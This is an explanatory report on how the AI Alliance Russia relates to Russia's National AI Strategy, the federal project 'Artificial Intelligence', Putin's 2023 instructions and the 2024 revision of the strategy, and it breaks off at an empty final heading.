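# The AI Alliance Russia in the National AI Strategy and the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"

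## How the Alliance and the National Strategy began in 2019

The AI Alliance Russia is an association of large Russian companies that develop or use artificial intelligence. Six founders agreed to form it in November 2019: the state-owned bank Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group, the mobile operator MTS, the oil producer Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign fund. A month earlier, President Vladimir Putin had approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030. The strategy was revised in 2024 and remains the framework for Russian policy on AI.

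AI Alliance Russia has a much smaller role in the official papers of 2019 than on its own website, where it calls itself the "primary driving force behind AI advancement in Russia". Companies did most of their work for the strategy that year before the Alliance existed or without it, and Sberbank did the largest part in its own name.

### Decree No. 490 and the text of the strategy

Putin signed Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019. The decree, published by the Kremlin as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), approved the strategy and gave the government until 15 December 2019 to amend the national programme "Digital Economy of the Russian Federation" and approve a new federal project, "Artificial Intelligence". The government also had to report to the president every year on the strategy's progress and provide money for it in each draft federal budget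 from 2020 to 2030.

A federal project is a funded state programme with targets, deadlines and responsible officials, within a larger national programme. The strategy sets out aims with hardly any figures, so the federal project had to supply the figures and the money. The project came late; Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021), in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, date its approval to August 2020.

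Paragraph 24 of the strategy sets six tasks: to support scientific research, to develop software that uses AI, to improve the supply and quality of data, to make hardware more available, to train specialists and inform the public, and to build a system of regulation. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that the strategy had no budget and only vague measures of progress, and that it did not specify who led the government commission that would coordinate the work.

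The 2019 text does not mention the Alliance, whose companies signed their agreement a month later. But paragraph 54 calls for a similar body, an "association" of organisations that develop and introduce AI, which would coordinate the work of business and science on the strategy. The match is less close in the Russian original, the Kremlin's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), which uses *obyedineniye*, a general term for a union of organisations. The Alliance later took the specific legal form of an *assotsiatsiya*.

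Under paragraph 56, the government was to draw up an action plan with the participation of this unnamed body. The plan was to include indicators, target values for 2024 and 2030, and a description of the risks, and the government was then to coordinate and monitor the strategy with the same body. Under paragraph 59, the strategy is to be amended every three years, based on proposals the government prepares with the body, and the two are to report jointly on the results of the monitoring.

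If the Alliance is the body in paragraph 54, it had a formal claim from the start to take part in planning, monitoring and revision. The Russian Ministry of Economic Development did not identify it as that body in 2019. The ministry's December notice, *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), says businesses formed the Alliance to deal with the industry's problems and does not mention paragraph 54.

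### Who drafted the strategy

According to Petrella and colleagues, Putin instructed the government in February 2019 to prepare a national AI strategy, and officials passed the job to Sberbank. Bendett (2019) writes in *Sneak Preview* that the president gave the bank an order in May, which is compatible with that account. At a meeting on 30 May, more than four months before the decree, Putin called for much more research funding, the state news agency TASS reported in *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov put the cost of a possible federal project at about $1.3 billion over six years, according to the same report.

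Sberbank's draft went to Putin for review in the summer. Judging by Bendett's summary, which relies on Russian press coverage, the draft was more specific than the strategy Putin signed. In the draft, at least half of Russian schools were to use AI to tailor teaching to each child, and AI specialists were to earn as much as their counterparts in the ten leading countries. The approved text includes only general aims of better education and competitive pay. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences objected to parts of the draft, including its definition of AI.

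Petrella and colleagues, citing a July 2019 article in the newspaper Vedomosti, name Yandex, Mail.ru Group and Gazprom Neft as reported contributors to the strategy, though they regard the document as Sberbank's. The economy ministry listed the "formulation and approval" of the strategy among its own completed tasks for 2019.

A ministry can be responsible for a document that a company drafted, so these claims conflict less than they seem to. The evidence that Sberbank was the main drafter is fairly strong. Bendett reported it before the decree and Petrella and colleagues reported it afterward, although both rely heavily on the Russian press. It is unclear how much of the draft officials rewrote between the summer and October.

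Four of the Alliance's six founders therefore had a hand in the strategy, on this account. They took part as separate companies.

### Sberbank's agreement with the government

In 2019, companies became involved in AI policy through an agreement between the government and Sberbank, a government subcommittee co-chaired by Sberbank's head, and the Alliance.

Under the "agreement of intent", Sberbank would prepare a "roadmap" for developing and financing AI, and the government would approve it. RDIF signed a separate agreement on attracting investment together with foreign partners. According to the ministry, the roadmap would cover the results of the federal project and Sberbank's and RDIF's own measures, and the ministry would coordinate its implementation.

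Sberbank had already written one AI roadmap. Earlier in 2019, under a different part of the Digital Economy programme, the government had asked state-owned companies to plan the development of individual technologies. The defence conglomerate Rostec took 5G, the nuclear corporation Rosatom took quantum computing and Sberbank took AI. The government approved Sberbank's plan in October 2019, with an estimated cost of 392 billion roubles ($5.13 billion), of which about 57 billion would come from the budget.

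Petrella and colleagues treat this as the only AI roadmap, and report that by February 2020 its cost had fallen to 244 billion roubles, with 91 billion from the federal budget. There were probably two roadmaps, because in December 2019 the ministry still listed the one under the agreement as unfinished, two months after the government had approved the other. The federal budget's share also rose while the total fell, and the new share almost equals the 90.5 billion roubles that the federal project originally called for, which would make sense if the February figures are for the roadmap that incorporated the federal project.

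Sberbank said it was ready to pay 112 billion of the 244 billion roubles. Almost 55 billion of this, or nearly half, was for AI applications in its own business, 34 billion for designing and developing software, 13 billion for research and 4.5 billion for better data. Petrella and colleagues think the bank would probably have made such investments in its own business anyway.

### The subcommittee of November 2019

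Resolution No. 1500 of 23 November 2019 created a subcommittee on AI within the Government Commission on Digital Development, the body to which the strategy assigns overall coordination. The economy minister and German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive and himself a former economy minister, were its co-chairs. (The ministry's notice bears the date 4 December 2019 but names Maxim Reshetnikov, who became minister in January 2020, so officials must have updated it later.)

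The subcommittee considered proposals on AI, coordinated the federal project, assisted with the roadmap and helped carry out the government's agreements with Sberbank and RDIF. Gref co-chaired the subcommittee while heading Sberbank.

The ministry said the subcommittee's purpose was to coordinate federal authorities and "business and science organizations". This overlaps with the job paragraph 54 had reserved for the unnamed association. The ministry's list of the subcommittee's tasks does not mention the Alliance.

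### How the Alliance took shape

Gref announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference. In TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, he described it as a public-private partnership open to companies of any size. He named Akimov as its partner in government and said the economy ministry was in charge of AI. The companies signed the agreement the next day.

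The Alliance's members did not at first intend to create a legal entity. EWDN, a technology news site, reported, citing Vedomosti, that the Alliance would work through whatever vehicles suited a project, such as investment funds or private companies. The members planned to build and test AI components together, train staff, agree on common principles for using data and help write new regulations. They did not plan to ask for state budget money.

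Within about a year the companies had changed their minds about the legal form. AI Alliance Russia's press release of 1 December, *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020), reports the first meeting of the Alliance's Council since the Alliance was registered as an association. A few weeks earlier Kirill Bulatov, then the Alliance's director, had told TASS that the member companies provided the budget and had joined together mainly to solve their own business problems.

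The same press release contains an early link to the strategy. One of the Alliance's working groups, led by experts from MTS, set out to write "unified and updated" methods for describing, collecting and labelling data. The phrase comes almost word for word from paragraph 38 of the strategy. The Alliance chose this task from the strategy rather than being assigned it.

A supervisory board now governs the association. Its chairman is Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. At least one newer member also has a seat, held by the head of Rusagro Tech, part of a farming group (AI Alliance Russia, 2024). The board approves the director, and in March 2025 it chose Valeria Vorobyova, who had run the economy ministry's Department of Strategic Development and Innovation since 2022. There she oversaw the development of the National Strategy and the implementation of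 the federal project, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025). The same department issued the notice of December 2019, so the official who was responsible for the policy in government now manages the companies' association.

The Alliance has a Science Council and six industry clubs below its board. Skoltech (2024), a Moscow research university, describes the council as made up of leading Russian AI scientists. The clubs cover finance, farming, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and construction (AI Alliance Russia, *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption*, 2026).

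Membership has grown well beyond the founders, but the home page shows participants only as logos and the words "and others". Elsewhere on the site, managers from Sberbank, MTS AI, Gazprom Neft, the steelmaker Severstal, the petrochemicals company Sibur, the fertiliser producer Uralchem, the property developer Samolet and Rusagro comment on the revised strategy as leaders of the Alliance. AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026) also names Yandex and T-Technologies, the group behind T-Bank. The association is separate from the AI Alliance Network of December 2024, an international body that UNIDO's *AI Alliance Network* describes as an informal, voluntary network.

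### Sberbank's role and the Alliance's

Petrella and colleagues conclude from the events of 2019 and 2020 that state-owned firms, rather than the government or the private sector, lead Russia's AI strategy. They attribute Sberbank's position partly to Gref's reputation for modernising the bank through technology. They also suspect that some Kremlin officials wanted to keep AI investment away from the military and the security services. Rostec's subsidiaries did not compete to write the AI roadmap. Yandex, the country's largest technology company, was privately owned and had Americans on its board, and the Kremlin distrusted it.

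CSET, by contrast, called the approach state-led, and Bendett saw a "top-down" push by state-run and state-affiliated institutions. The disagreement is partly over whether a state-owned bank counts as the state. The ministry's notice supports Petrella and colleagues' view that Sberbank wrote the plans, but it also shows that the government put a ministry in charge of the federal project and kept the power to approve Sberbank's roadmap.

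Petrella and colleagues discuss the Alliance only briefly. They saw "little visible cooperation" among its members and credit it with one success, lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", which relax ordinary rules so that companies can test new technology. Their evidence for the first judgement is thin, a Dutch government factsheet from July 2020. A few weeks after they finished their article in November 2020, the Alliance reported that its members had analysed more than 600 degree programmes at 80 universities, opened a library of over 40 AI projects and begun testing AI lessons in schools. This is the Alliance's own account, and it answers the charge of inactivity, but it concerns education and publicity and is not evidence of influence over the strategy or the federal project.

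Sberbank and the Alliance were separate actors, despite the overlap in people. The strategy predates the Alliance, and one member offered the 112 billion roubles, which were not a joint commitment. Yandex was also a founding member, but it had no roadmap to write and its head did not co-chair the subcommittee. Counting Sberbank's government commissions as the Alliance's would make Yandex look like a full partner in national planning when, as Petrella and colleagues show, the government was keeping it at a distance.

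## The federal project of 2021 to 2024

The federal project "Artificial Intelligence" added the figures, deadlines and budget that the strategy had lacked in 2019. The project's passport mentions the Alliance once, in a line about a school olympiad. Alliance experts also wrote a Code of Ethics that signatories adopted at one of the project's events, although the passport did not require one. Member companies, above all Sberbank, did much more under their own names than through the Alliance.

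### Tasks, targets and money

The passport, *Паспорт федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»* (2020), is an annex to the minutes of the 27 August 2020 meeting of the presidium of the Government Commission on Digital Development. The project was to run from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2024. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko oversaw it, and Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy economy minister, headed it. Its administrator was Rustam Tikhonov, then head of the economy ministry's Department of Strategic Development and Innovation, which Valeria Vorobyova led before she became the Alliance's director.

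The tasks fall into seven groups: AI software, research, training, hardware, regulation, publicity and community building, and the introduction of AI in industry and government together with better data. Most of this follows paragraph 24 of the strategy, but the seventh group adds separate plans for health, farming, transport, energy, manufacturing and several federal agencies, including customs and the patent office.

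The passport sets dozens of targets. These are five of them:

| Target | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers at top-tier AI conferences, per year | 33 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 90 |
| AI specialists trained, per year | 650 | 1,916 | 2,434 | 2,128 | 4,241 |
| AI developers with state support, cumulative | 0 | 247 | 620 | 920 | 1,199 |
| Research centres supported, per year | – | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
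| AI standards approved or updated, per year | – | 0 | 32 | 40 | 39 |

Some of the other targets were very ambitious. By 2024, every school pupil was to take a module on AI, and 5,000 driverless vehicles were to be on public roads and other transport infrastructure. When officials wrote the passport, they had no approved method for calculating any of its six main indicators. One of these, the satisfaction of AI specialists with working conditions in Russia, had no target.

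The budget was 36.3 billion roubles over four years, of which 29.4 billion was to come from the federal budget and 6.9 billion from outside the state budget. This is about 40% of the 90.5 billion roubles that the project originally called for. Part of the gap may be due to accounting, because the passport gives no sums for the seventh group, whose work ministries were to fund from their own digital programmes.

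Only three lines of the budget include off-budget money. The largest sum, 5 billion roubles, is for trials of AI products that the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation fund, would support with grants to the customers. Another 1.6 billion is for the research centres and 283 million is for hackathons. The passport does not break these sums down by company, and none of them is a contribution from the Alliance.

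*National strategy*, a page of the government's National portal in the field of AI, gives lower totals for the project of 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. The most likely reason is a later cut, but the portal does not explain the difference. It also lists new officials in charge, Dmitry Grigorenko and Grigory Borisenko, who was a deputy minister of digital development by December 2024.

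### The school olympiad

The Alliance appears in the part of the passport on schools, which provided for a national AI olympiad every year from 2021 "with the involvement of companies of the Artificial Intelligence Alliance". The olympiad would give pupils an advantage in university admissions.

This assignment is small and vague. It is addressed to the member companies and gives the association itself nothing to do. The passport does not specify whether the companies should write the problems, judge the entries or offer prizes, and sets no target for the number of participants. The olympiad shares a budget line with teacher training and the new school modules. The line is 380 million roubles over four years, about 1% of the total, and all of it is federal money, so the planners did not count on the companies to pay.

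Officials evidently changed the passport later, since the science ministry's reports for 2023 and 2024 number the same results differently. The count of one mention therefore applies only to the August 2020 text. The Alliance's early work was largely in education, which would explain why that text mentions it only in connection with an olympiad.

### Companies in the research centres

Companies played a larger part in the research centres. The passport required at least six centres in each year from 2021, working on subjects that included "strong" AI (systems with broad, human-like abilities), trustworthy software and ethics. Together they had to attract at least six industrial partners. In October 2021 the organisers chose Skoltech, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, Innopolis University, ITMO University and HSE University.

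The partners' expected share of the cost grew. In the passport, off-budget sources cover 1.6 billion of 7.3 billion roubles, or 22%. HSE University's *Концепция Национального центра развития искусственного интеллекта* (2022) gives the plan by June 2022 as 5.4 billion from the federal budget and 2.5 billion, almost a third of the total, from industrial partners. The same document elsewhere puts the total at about 7 billion, so the 2.5 billion figure may be too high. Under the successor project, partners must add at least 30% of the budget, as Skoltech (2025) reported when its centre won a new grant.

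At least two of the Alliance's founders were partners of the university centres. Sberbank (now Sber) lists itself in *Academic partners* as a partner of the centres at HSE, Skoltech and MIPT. Gazprom Neft worked with ITMO on a system that helps engineers plan oil and gas field development. Each company made its own arrangements with the universities.

Sber also lists four centres from a second round of selection, and attributes all seven to the federal project. The attribution is doubtful for the second round, because in March 2023 ANO Digital Economy, a non-profit through which companies and experts advised on the Digital Economy programme, described those centres as part of the government's AI roadmap with Sberbank. They were to produce working systems for particular industries, because the first six had concentrated on basic research. Fewer than 1% of the first six centres' staff left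 Russia or moved elsewhere in 2022, when many programmers emigrated. The president's instructions of 2023 included extending support for the centres.

### The reporting chain

Reporting on the project began with the Centre of Expertise, a unit of the Analytical Center, the government's in-house research organisation. The passport gave it 897 million roubles over four years and a long list of duties. Each year it had to:

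- monitor both the federal project and the National Strategy, and check that the first was in line with the second;
- calculate the project's indicators, and work out the methods for doing so;
- measure how ready companies in ten industries were to adopt AI;
- send a report on its work to the Ministry of Economic Development.

It would also help write the strategy's action plan. A body that depended on a state subsidy thus did the planning and monitoring work that the unnamed association was supposed to share under paragraph 56.

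Other ministries reported directly to the government after the economy ministry had agreed the text of their reports. The science ministry covered research and universities, the education ministry schools, and the Ministry of Industry and Trade hardware. The government in turn reported to the president every year.

The Alliance had no reporting duty at any point in this chain. Even the olympiad fell within the education ministry's report.

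Sberbank probably hosted the federal project's "Competence Centre", a separate body from the Centre of Expertise. Under the project's passport, the Competence Centre had to report to the economy ministry every year on the progress of AI regulation, and a working group would discuss its findings. The passport does not identify the host. But ANO Digital Economy's *Итоги деятельности рабочей группы «Искусственный интеллект» АНО ЦЭ в 2023 году* (2023) includes thanks from one of the organisation's managers to "the Competence Centre based at Sberbank" for analysing material for the working group and taking its proposals to government bodies. Mikhail Skvirsky, who attended the group's meeting that December, headed a Sberbank unit called the Centre for the Implementation of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence". If the two Competence Centres are the same, as the name suggests, a leading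 AI developer was monitoring AI regulation for the ministry.

The working group was the main place where business and the ministries discussed the project. It held 29 meetings in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Sergei Plugotarenko, the head of ANO Digital Economy, described it as the programme's "second key", a check by outside experts on what officials proposed. At the group's last meeting of 2024, staff of Sberbank, Yandex and Gazprom Neft, officials and university researchers received certificates for their contribution to the federal project. *АНО ЦЭ подвела итоги деятельности рабочей группы «Искусственный интеллект» за 2024 год* (2024), ANO Digital Economy's account of that meeting, does not mention the Alliance.

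That account does mention paragraph 54 of the strategy, which refers to an unnamed association. Evgeny Osadchuk, who directs ANO Digital Economy's work on AI, said that in 2025 the working group should coordinate the business community in accordance with that paragraph. Five years on, a second organisation that already met regularly with the ministries was claiming the role that would have suited the Alliance best.

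### From the Centre of Expertise to the National Center

In June 2022 HSE University's academic council considered a plan to take over the Centre of Expertise and turn it into the National Center for AI Development. The plan mainly changed the centre's host institution, since HSE's concept called for 36 employees drawn from the existing staff and the same director, Sergei Nakvasin. The economy ministry would approve the director's appointment and the annual work plan, and confirm how much of the plan the centre had carried out. The Analytical Center kept a department for the research centres.

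The concept includes a commitment to work closely with "associations" in general and does not single out the Alliance. *National Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence under the Government*, the centre's page on the national portal, quotes a statement that the centre is "launching joint projects with Alliance companies". Here too the partners are the companies rather than the Alliance itself, and the page gives no examples of the projects.

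### The Code of Ethics

The Alliance's clearest contribution as a body is the Code of Ethics in the Field of AI, which entered the federal project indirectly. The passport required the Centre of Expertise to hold an annual forum for public discussion of the ethics of using AI, but it did not require a code.

According to *Regulatory*, on the National portal in the field of AI, experts from the Alliance developed the code in 2021. The Centre of Expertise organised the first forum, "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", on 26 October of that year, with the signing ceremony as its main event. About 180 people attended in person, several thousand watched online, and seventeen organisations signed the code.

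The code is voluntary. Its main provisions put people's interests and rights first, make humans responsible in every case for the consequences of using AI, and call for honest information about the technology's capabilities and risks. Another provision places the development of AI above the interests of competition, which is unusual for an industry but suits an alliance whose members compete with one another.

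More than 160 organisations had signed the code by the end of 2022. The portal lists 383 organisations for 2024. It also lists 44 federal and 19 regional government bodies and 27 foreign organisations, but does not make clear whether the 383 includes them. In 2022 the signatories gained a commission for implementing the code. AI Alliance Russia hosts the list of signatories on its ethics site, so it still has a role in running the code it helped write.

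The evidence for the Alliance's authorship is stronger than the evidence for most of its claims, because it comes from a government portal. The passport had assigned both the portal and the forum to the Centre of Expertise. The companies' association provided the rules that companies would follow, with the occasion, organisers and money coming from the state.

### Results against targets

Russian researchers comfortably exceeded the project's publication targets. In 2023 they presented 83 papers at top-tier AI conferences against a plan of 60, according to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*. In 2024 they presented 111 against a plan of 90. They also published 165 articles in journals in the top quarter of their field, where the plan was again 90, as the ministry reported in *В 2024 году публикации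 по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78 against a target of 56. (An h-index of 78 means that 78 papers have at least 78 citations each.)

It is hard to credit the federal project with all of this, because the figures match a result in the passport that covers Russian research in general, including other programmes of the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences. The project budgeted no money for that result. The research centres, which the project did fund, had a separate, smaller target of 36 top-tier conference papers in 2024.

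The publications cannot be traced to the Alliance either. Sber counts 61 papers that the centres produced on its projects for leading journals and conferences from 2021 to 2024, and 29 studies that it commissioned from universities and scientific organisations. These are one company's results, and they include work by the second-round centres.

The project came closer to its plan for standards. The passport called for 111 by the end of 2024, and a page on the national portal from before the project ended reports 100 national standards for 2021 to 2024. A technical committee of more than 120 companies and government agencies worked on them. Alliance members may well have taken part, but the committee reported to the ministry and the standards agency independently of the Alliance.

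Only the Code of Ethics can be traced to the Alliance with any confidence. The olympiad was assigned to the Alliance's members, and the passport shows only what officials intended, not what the companies did.

Most of these figures count activity. Yefremov and Teslenko, of the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, argue in *Legal regulation of assessing the effectiveness and efficiency of technology policy* (2025) that officials across Russian technology policy, including AI, focus more on whether planned measures were carried out than on whether they helped advance the country's technology.

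The project's stated goal was for businesses and citizens to use mainly Russian AI products. Gokhberg, Turovets, Vishnevskiy and colleagues at HSE surveyed AI users and developers between 2022 and early 2024. In *Искусственный интеллект в России* (2025), they describe demand as still fragmentary, with most of it coming from large companies. Elsewhere, the obstacles included high prices, a shortage of specialists and basic operations that firms had yet to digitise.

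## The presidential instructions of 2023 and the revised strategy of 2024

Under the federal project, the Alliance's members had one vague task, which concerned a school olympiad. In January 2023 Putin gave the Alliance itself a role in AI policy by issuing a list of twelve instructions, five of which involve it by name. The instructions led to an award and a university ranking, both of which the Alliance helped to run. It also had a right to be consulted on the revision of the National Strategy, but no provision of the revised text can be traced to the Alliance.

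### Five items out of twelve

Putin approved a list of instructions, No. Pr-172, on 29 January 2023, after Sberbank's AI Journey conference of November 2022. The official text uses four wordings for the Alliance's role.

| Item | Who has to act | The Alliance's part | Main tasks | Responsible persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Government | Acts "jointly" with the government, as do "other interested organisations" | Change rules that hold back AI, help exports, create awards, list priority technologies every year | Mishustin, Maltseva |
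| 3 | Government | Participates | Introduce a system for evaluating Russian AI products, rank universities, develop cloud platforms | Mishustin, Maltseva |
| 4 | Government and two State Council commissions | Participates, with a state-backed productivity centre | Move public administration to automatic data collection and analysis | Mishustin, Sobyanin, Vorobyov, Solomon, Maltseva |
| 5 | Presidential administration and government | The two bring it in | Draft a decree amending the National Strategy | Vaino, Mishustin |
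| 9 | The Alliance | The president "recommends" that it act | Make proposals, advise organisations, compile a yearly handbook | Maltseva |

Item 2 comes closest to shared responsibility, although the Alliance shares it with an open-ended group of others. Under items 3 and 4, the government has to produce the result and the Alliance contributes. The Alliance's position is weakest under item 5, because the presidential administration and the government write the decree and can decide when to consult the Alliance and about what.

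In item 9, Putin gave the task to the Alliance alone, but only as a recommendation. He also used a recommendation for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in item 12, so the wording probably marks bodies outside the executive that he could not simply order to act. The recommendation to the Alliance still came with deadlines and a responsible person, like the orders to ministries.

That person was Natalya Maltseva. The list gives only surnames and initials, but the other people on it correspond to the organisations involved, as Gref does to Sberbank in item 10. Maltseva is named only in items that involve the Alliance, and she is the only person named where the Alliance acts alone, so she was almost certainly its director or another senior representative. Item 5, which covers the strategy, made Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and Anton Vaino, the head of the presidential administration,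 responsible, and named nobody from the Alliance.

These differences tend to disappear in English. Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects* describes Putin as "tasking" the Alliance with the proposals in item 9. The summary on the National portal in the field of AI applies "together with" the Alliance to all of item 3, and readers of its version of item 5 could take the Alliance for a full co-author of the decree.

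A less conspicuous task for the Alliance, under item 2, was to help the government draw up a list of the AI technologies and products most in demand, by 15 July 2023 and then every year. Item 1 required the government to take this list into account when it adjusted its digital strategies for each industry. Through the Alliance, companies that sell AI could therefore have gained real influence over which kinds of AI whole industries planned for. It is unclear whether the government and the Alliance ever produced the list.

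### The Alliance's own duties

Under item 9, the Alliance had until 1 October 2023 to propose further support for AI specialists. Two more sets of proposals were due on 15 October, one on support for new and existing AI projects and the other on giving Russian software developers access to anonymised personal data in the amounts they needed for machine learning.

The Alliance was also to advise organisations on machine learning, data processing and connected devices, and on setting up competence centres for their industries. It would compile a handbook of best practices every year and report annually, starting in October 2023. The Alliance was to lead this work with help from the digital and economy ministries, whereas under item 5 the government leads and brings in the Alliance.

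This gave the Alliance a reporting duty, which it had lacked under the federal project. The duty covered only the Alliance's own advice and its handbook.

The instruction on data covered something the member companies wanted for their own products. But the Duma's deadline for speeding up its work on a bill about anonymising personal data was 15 July, three months before the Alliance's proposals were due, so parliament did not have to wait for the companies before settling the basic rules.

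Little is known about what came of item 9. On its website, AI Alliance Russia describes a library of AI projects that have passed "multi-stage verification", which could serve as the handbook. But the Alliance had opened such a library by the end of 2020, so the instruction cannot have prompted it.

The Alliance was slow to take up the evaluation system in item 3, which businesses were supposed to be using by 1 October 2023. On 24 November it announced plans to work on standard data sets and benchmarks for machine-learning models. Its platform later hosted MERA, a benchmark that compares language models that work in Russian. Teams from Sber and MTS AI worked on MERA with Skoltech and HSE University. The single system that Pr-172 called for was much broader, since it was meant to evaluate Russian products that use AI.

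### The "AI Leaders" award

Item 2 called for yearly awards for young scientists and engineers, and for companies, regions and municipalities that had introduced AI successfully. The awards were to be set up by 15 October 2023. The official description of the "AI Leaders" award cites this instruction as its basis. The Alliance and ANO Digital Economy organised the award with the government's support.

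They presented the first awards at AI Journey in 2023:

| Category | Applications | Admitted to the vote | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 70 | 32 | 3 |
| Companies | 167 | 57 | 5 |
| Regions and cities | 54 | 42 | 5 |

Scientists had to be under 35 and to have published at a top-tier conference between 2021 and 2023. Each of the three winning scientists received 1 million roubles, and winners in the other categories received trophies and diplomas. Companies and regions had to show that they had measured the effect of their projects.

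One of the winning scientists worked at Yandex Research, part of a founding member of the Alliance, and the other two worked at MIPT and Skoltech, universities with research centres under the federal project. The company awards went to two farming businesses, Sheremetyevo airport, the aluminium producer Rusal and a Moscow centre for medical diagnostics. None of these five founded the Alliance or is among the members whose managers comment on the strategy on its website, so the Alliance does not seem to have used the award mainly to honour its own companies.

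The award is the task in Pr-172 that the Alliance most clearly helped carry out. It had a precedent in the AI Russia Awards, a contest for business uses of AI with 17 finalists, which the Alliance's website reported on in 2021. The president's instruction called for a national award that also covered scientists and regions.

### The university ranking

Pr-172 required the government, with the Alliance's participation, to rank universities by 15 July 2023 on how well they trained AI specialists. It set graduates' earnings in their first year of work in their field as the main measure. This measure reflects an employer's idea of quality and favours universities whose graduates go to well-paying companies, as well as universities in cities with high wages.

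The Alliance presented the ranking at AI Journey that November, four months late. In December its companies met with universities to discuss the methodology and key criteria. The Alliance says the ranking has Putin's support. It is unclear how much weight salaries have had in the published editions.

Pr-172 required only one ranking, but the Alliance continued to publish new editions. The third, in August 2025, covered 203 universities in 68 regions and placed five in the top group, including HSE University for the first time. The Alliance announced another edition in July 2026 at a conference that Sberbank hosted for more than 140 university leaders. The newspaper Sankt-Peterburgskie Vedomosti described the 2026 ranking as the product of a presidential instruction.

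Over three years, the university ranking changed from a government task in which the Alliance was to participate into an Alliance publication, still backed by the president's instruction. The Alliance has a stronger claim to the ranking than to anything else in Pr-172. The arrangement also lets companies that recruit AI graduates grade the universities that train them.

### The government's AI headquarters

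On 21 July 2023 the government created a "headquarters" to speed up and control work on AI instructions from the president and the government. The deadline for the strategy amendment had passed seven weeks earlier and the deadline for the ranking six days earlier, so the delays may well have been the reason.

According to the National portal in the field of AI's *Operational headquarters*, the headquarters consists of the officials in charge of digital transformation at federal bodies, together with representatives of business and academia. The page lists six achievements in which it took part:

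- an updated National Strategy;
- the award for scientists, companies and regions;
- the national ranking of universities;
- the selection of a second wave of research centres;
- the first calculation of an "intellectual maturity index", which measures how far industries and public bodies have adopted AI;
- an experiment in which the state-backed productivity centre helped spread AI through the economy.

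Pr-172 had given the Alliance a part in the first three, but the page does not mention the Alliance. The Alliance's announcement of the talks on the ranking mentions the president but not the headquarters. Both accounts can be true, since the headquarters coordinated officials and the Alliance did much of the visible work on the award and the ranking. But little can be concluded from either organisation's list of achievements alone.

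### A revision more than eight months late

The strategy was to be amended every three years, and the first amendment had been due in October 2022. Item 5 of Pr-172 required the draft decree to be ready by 1 June 2023 and to include measures for the "widespread" introduction of AI in the economy, social services and public administration.

At AI Journey on 24 November 2023, Putin said he would approve the new edition shortly. Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* reports that he attributed the amendments to the technology's rapid growth and first mentioned broader research into generative AI and large language models. Item 5 had not mentioned either. The aims of the revision had evidently grown during 2023, which may explain some of the delay.

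In the same speech, Putin asked the Alliance, the government and the Russian Academy of Sciences to propose a way for Russian scientists to use the country's supercomputers, with special benefits for students and schoolchildren. He told the government and the Alliance's companies that supercomputer capacity had to grow at least tenfold. He also wanted the government and the Alliance to create an AI training programme for company heads and officials, according to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023).

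Putin signed the revision on 15 February 2024. DataGuidance's notice *Russia* and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* both identify it as Decree No. 124, which amends Decree No. 490 of 2019 and the strategy attached to it.

### What Decree No. 124 changed

TASS reported the day after the signing that the amendments run to about 40 pages. Werner, a journalist at the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes them more fully in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (2024).

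The most important change is that the strategy now has measurable targets, which CSET had criticised the 2019 text for lacking. They cover supercomputer power, AI's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), the market for AI services, research publications, education, workforce skills, public trust and business use of AI.

Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* gives two of the targets for 2030. AI's contribution to GDP is to reach about 11.2 trillion roubles, up from 0.2 trillion in 2022, and 95% of economic sectors are to be ready for AI. Artem Petrov, head of Rusagro Tech and a member of the Alliance's supervisory board, describes the second target more exactly as the share of priority sectors with a "high readiness" to introduce AI.

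The revision expands the 2019 list of six main tasks to include the adoption of AI across all sectors, as item 5 had required, and support for AI developers. It also makes "trusted" AI mandatory where the technology could do harm.

Summaries of the revised strategy present some older content as new. Human rights, security, technological sovereignty and competition were already among the principles in the 2019 text. DataGuidance lists "dataset" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new definitions, but the 2019 text defined a data set and explained what strong AI meant. The definitions of an "artificial intelligence model" and of "large generative models", however, reflect changes in the field.

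The 2024 strategy describes Russia's position more soberly than the 2019 version, which listed the country's digital infrastructure among its advantages. The problems it lists include a shortage of computing power, dependence on imported hardware, a lack of specialists, low adoption in government, legal barriers, poor data and cyberattacks. It attributes new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning the sanctions of 2022 and 2023.

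The decree set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI in the new national programme for a data economy up to 2030. That programme would cover AI policy after the first federal project ended that December. Federal agencies had to follow the strategy in their plans for each sector, and the decree recommended that regional and local governments do the same. State-owned companies were to include AI in their corporate strategies, a duty that in substance dates from 2019.

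### Where the 11.2 trillion roubles came from

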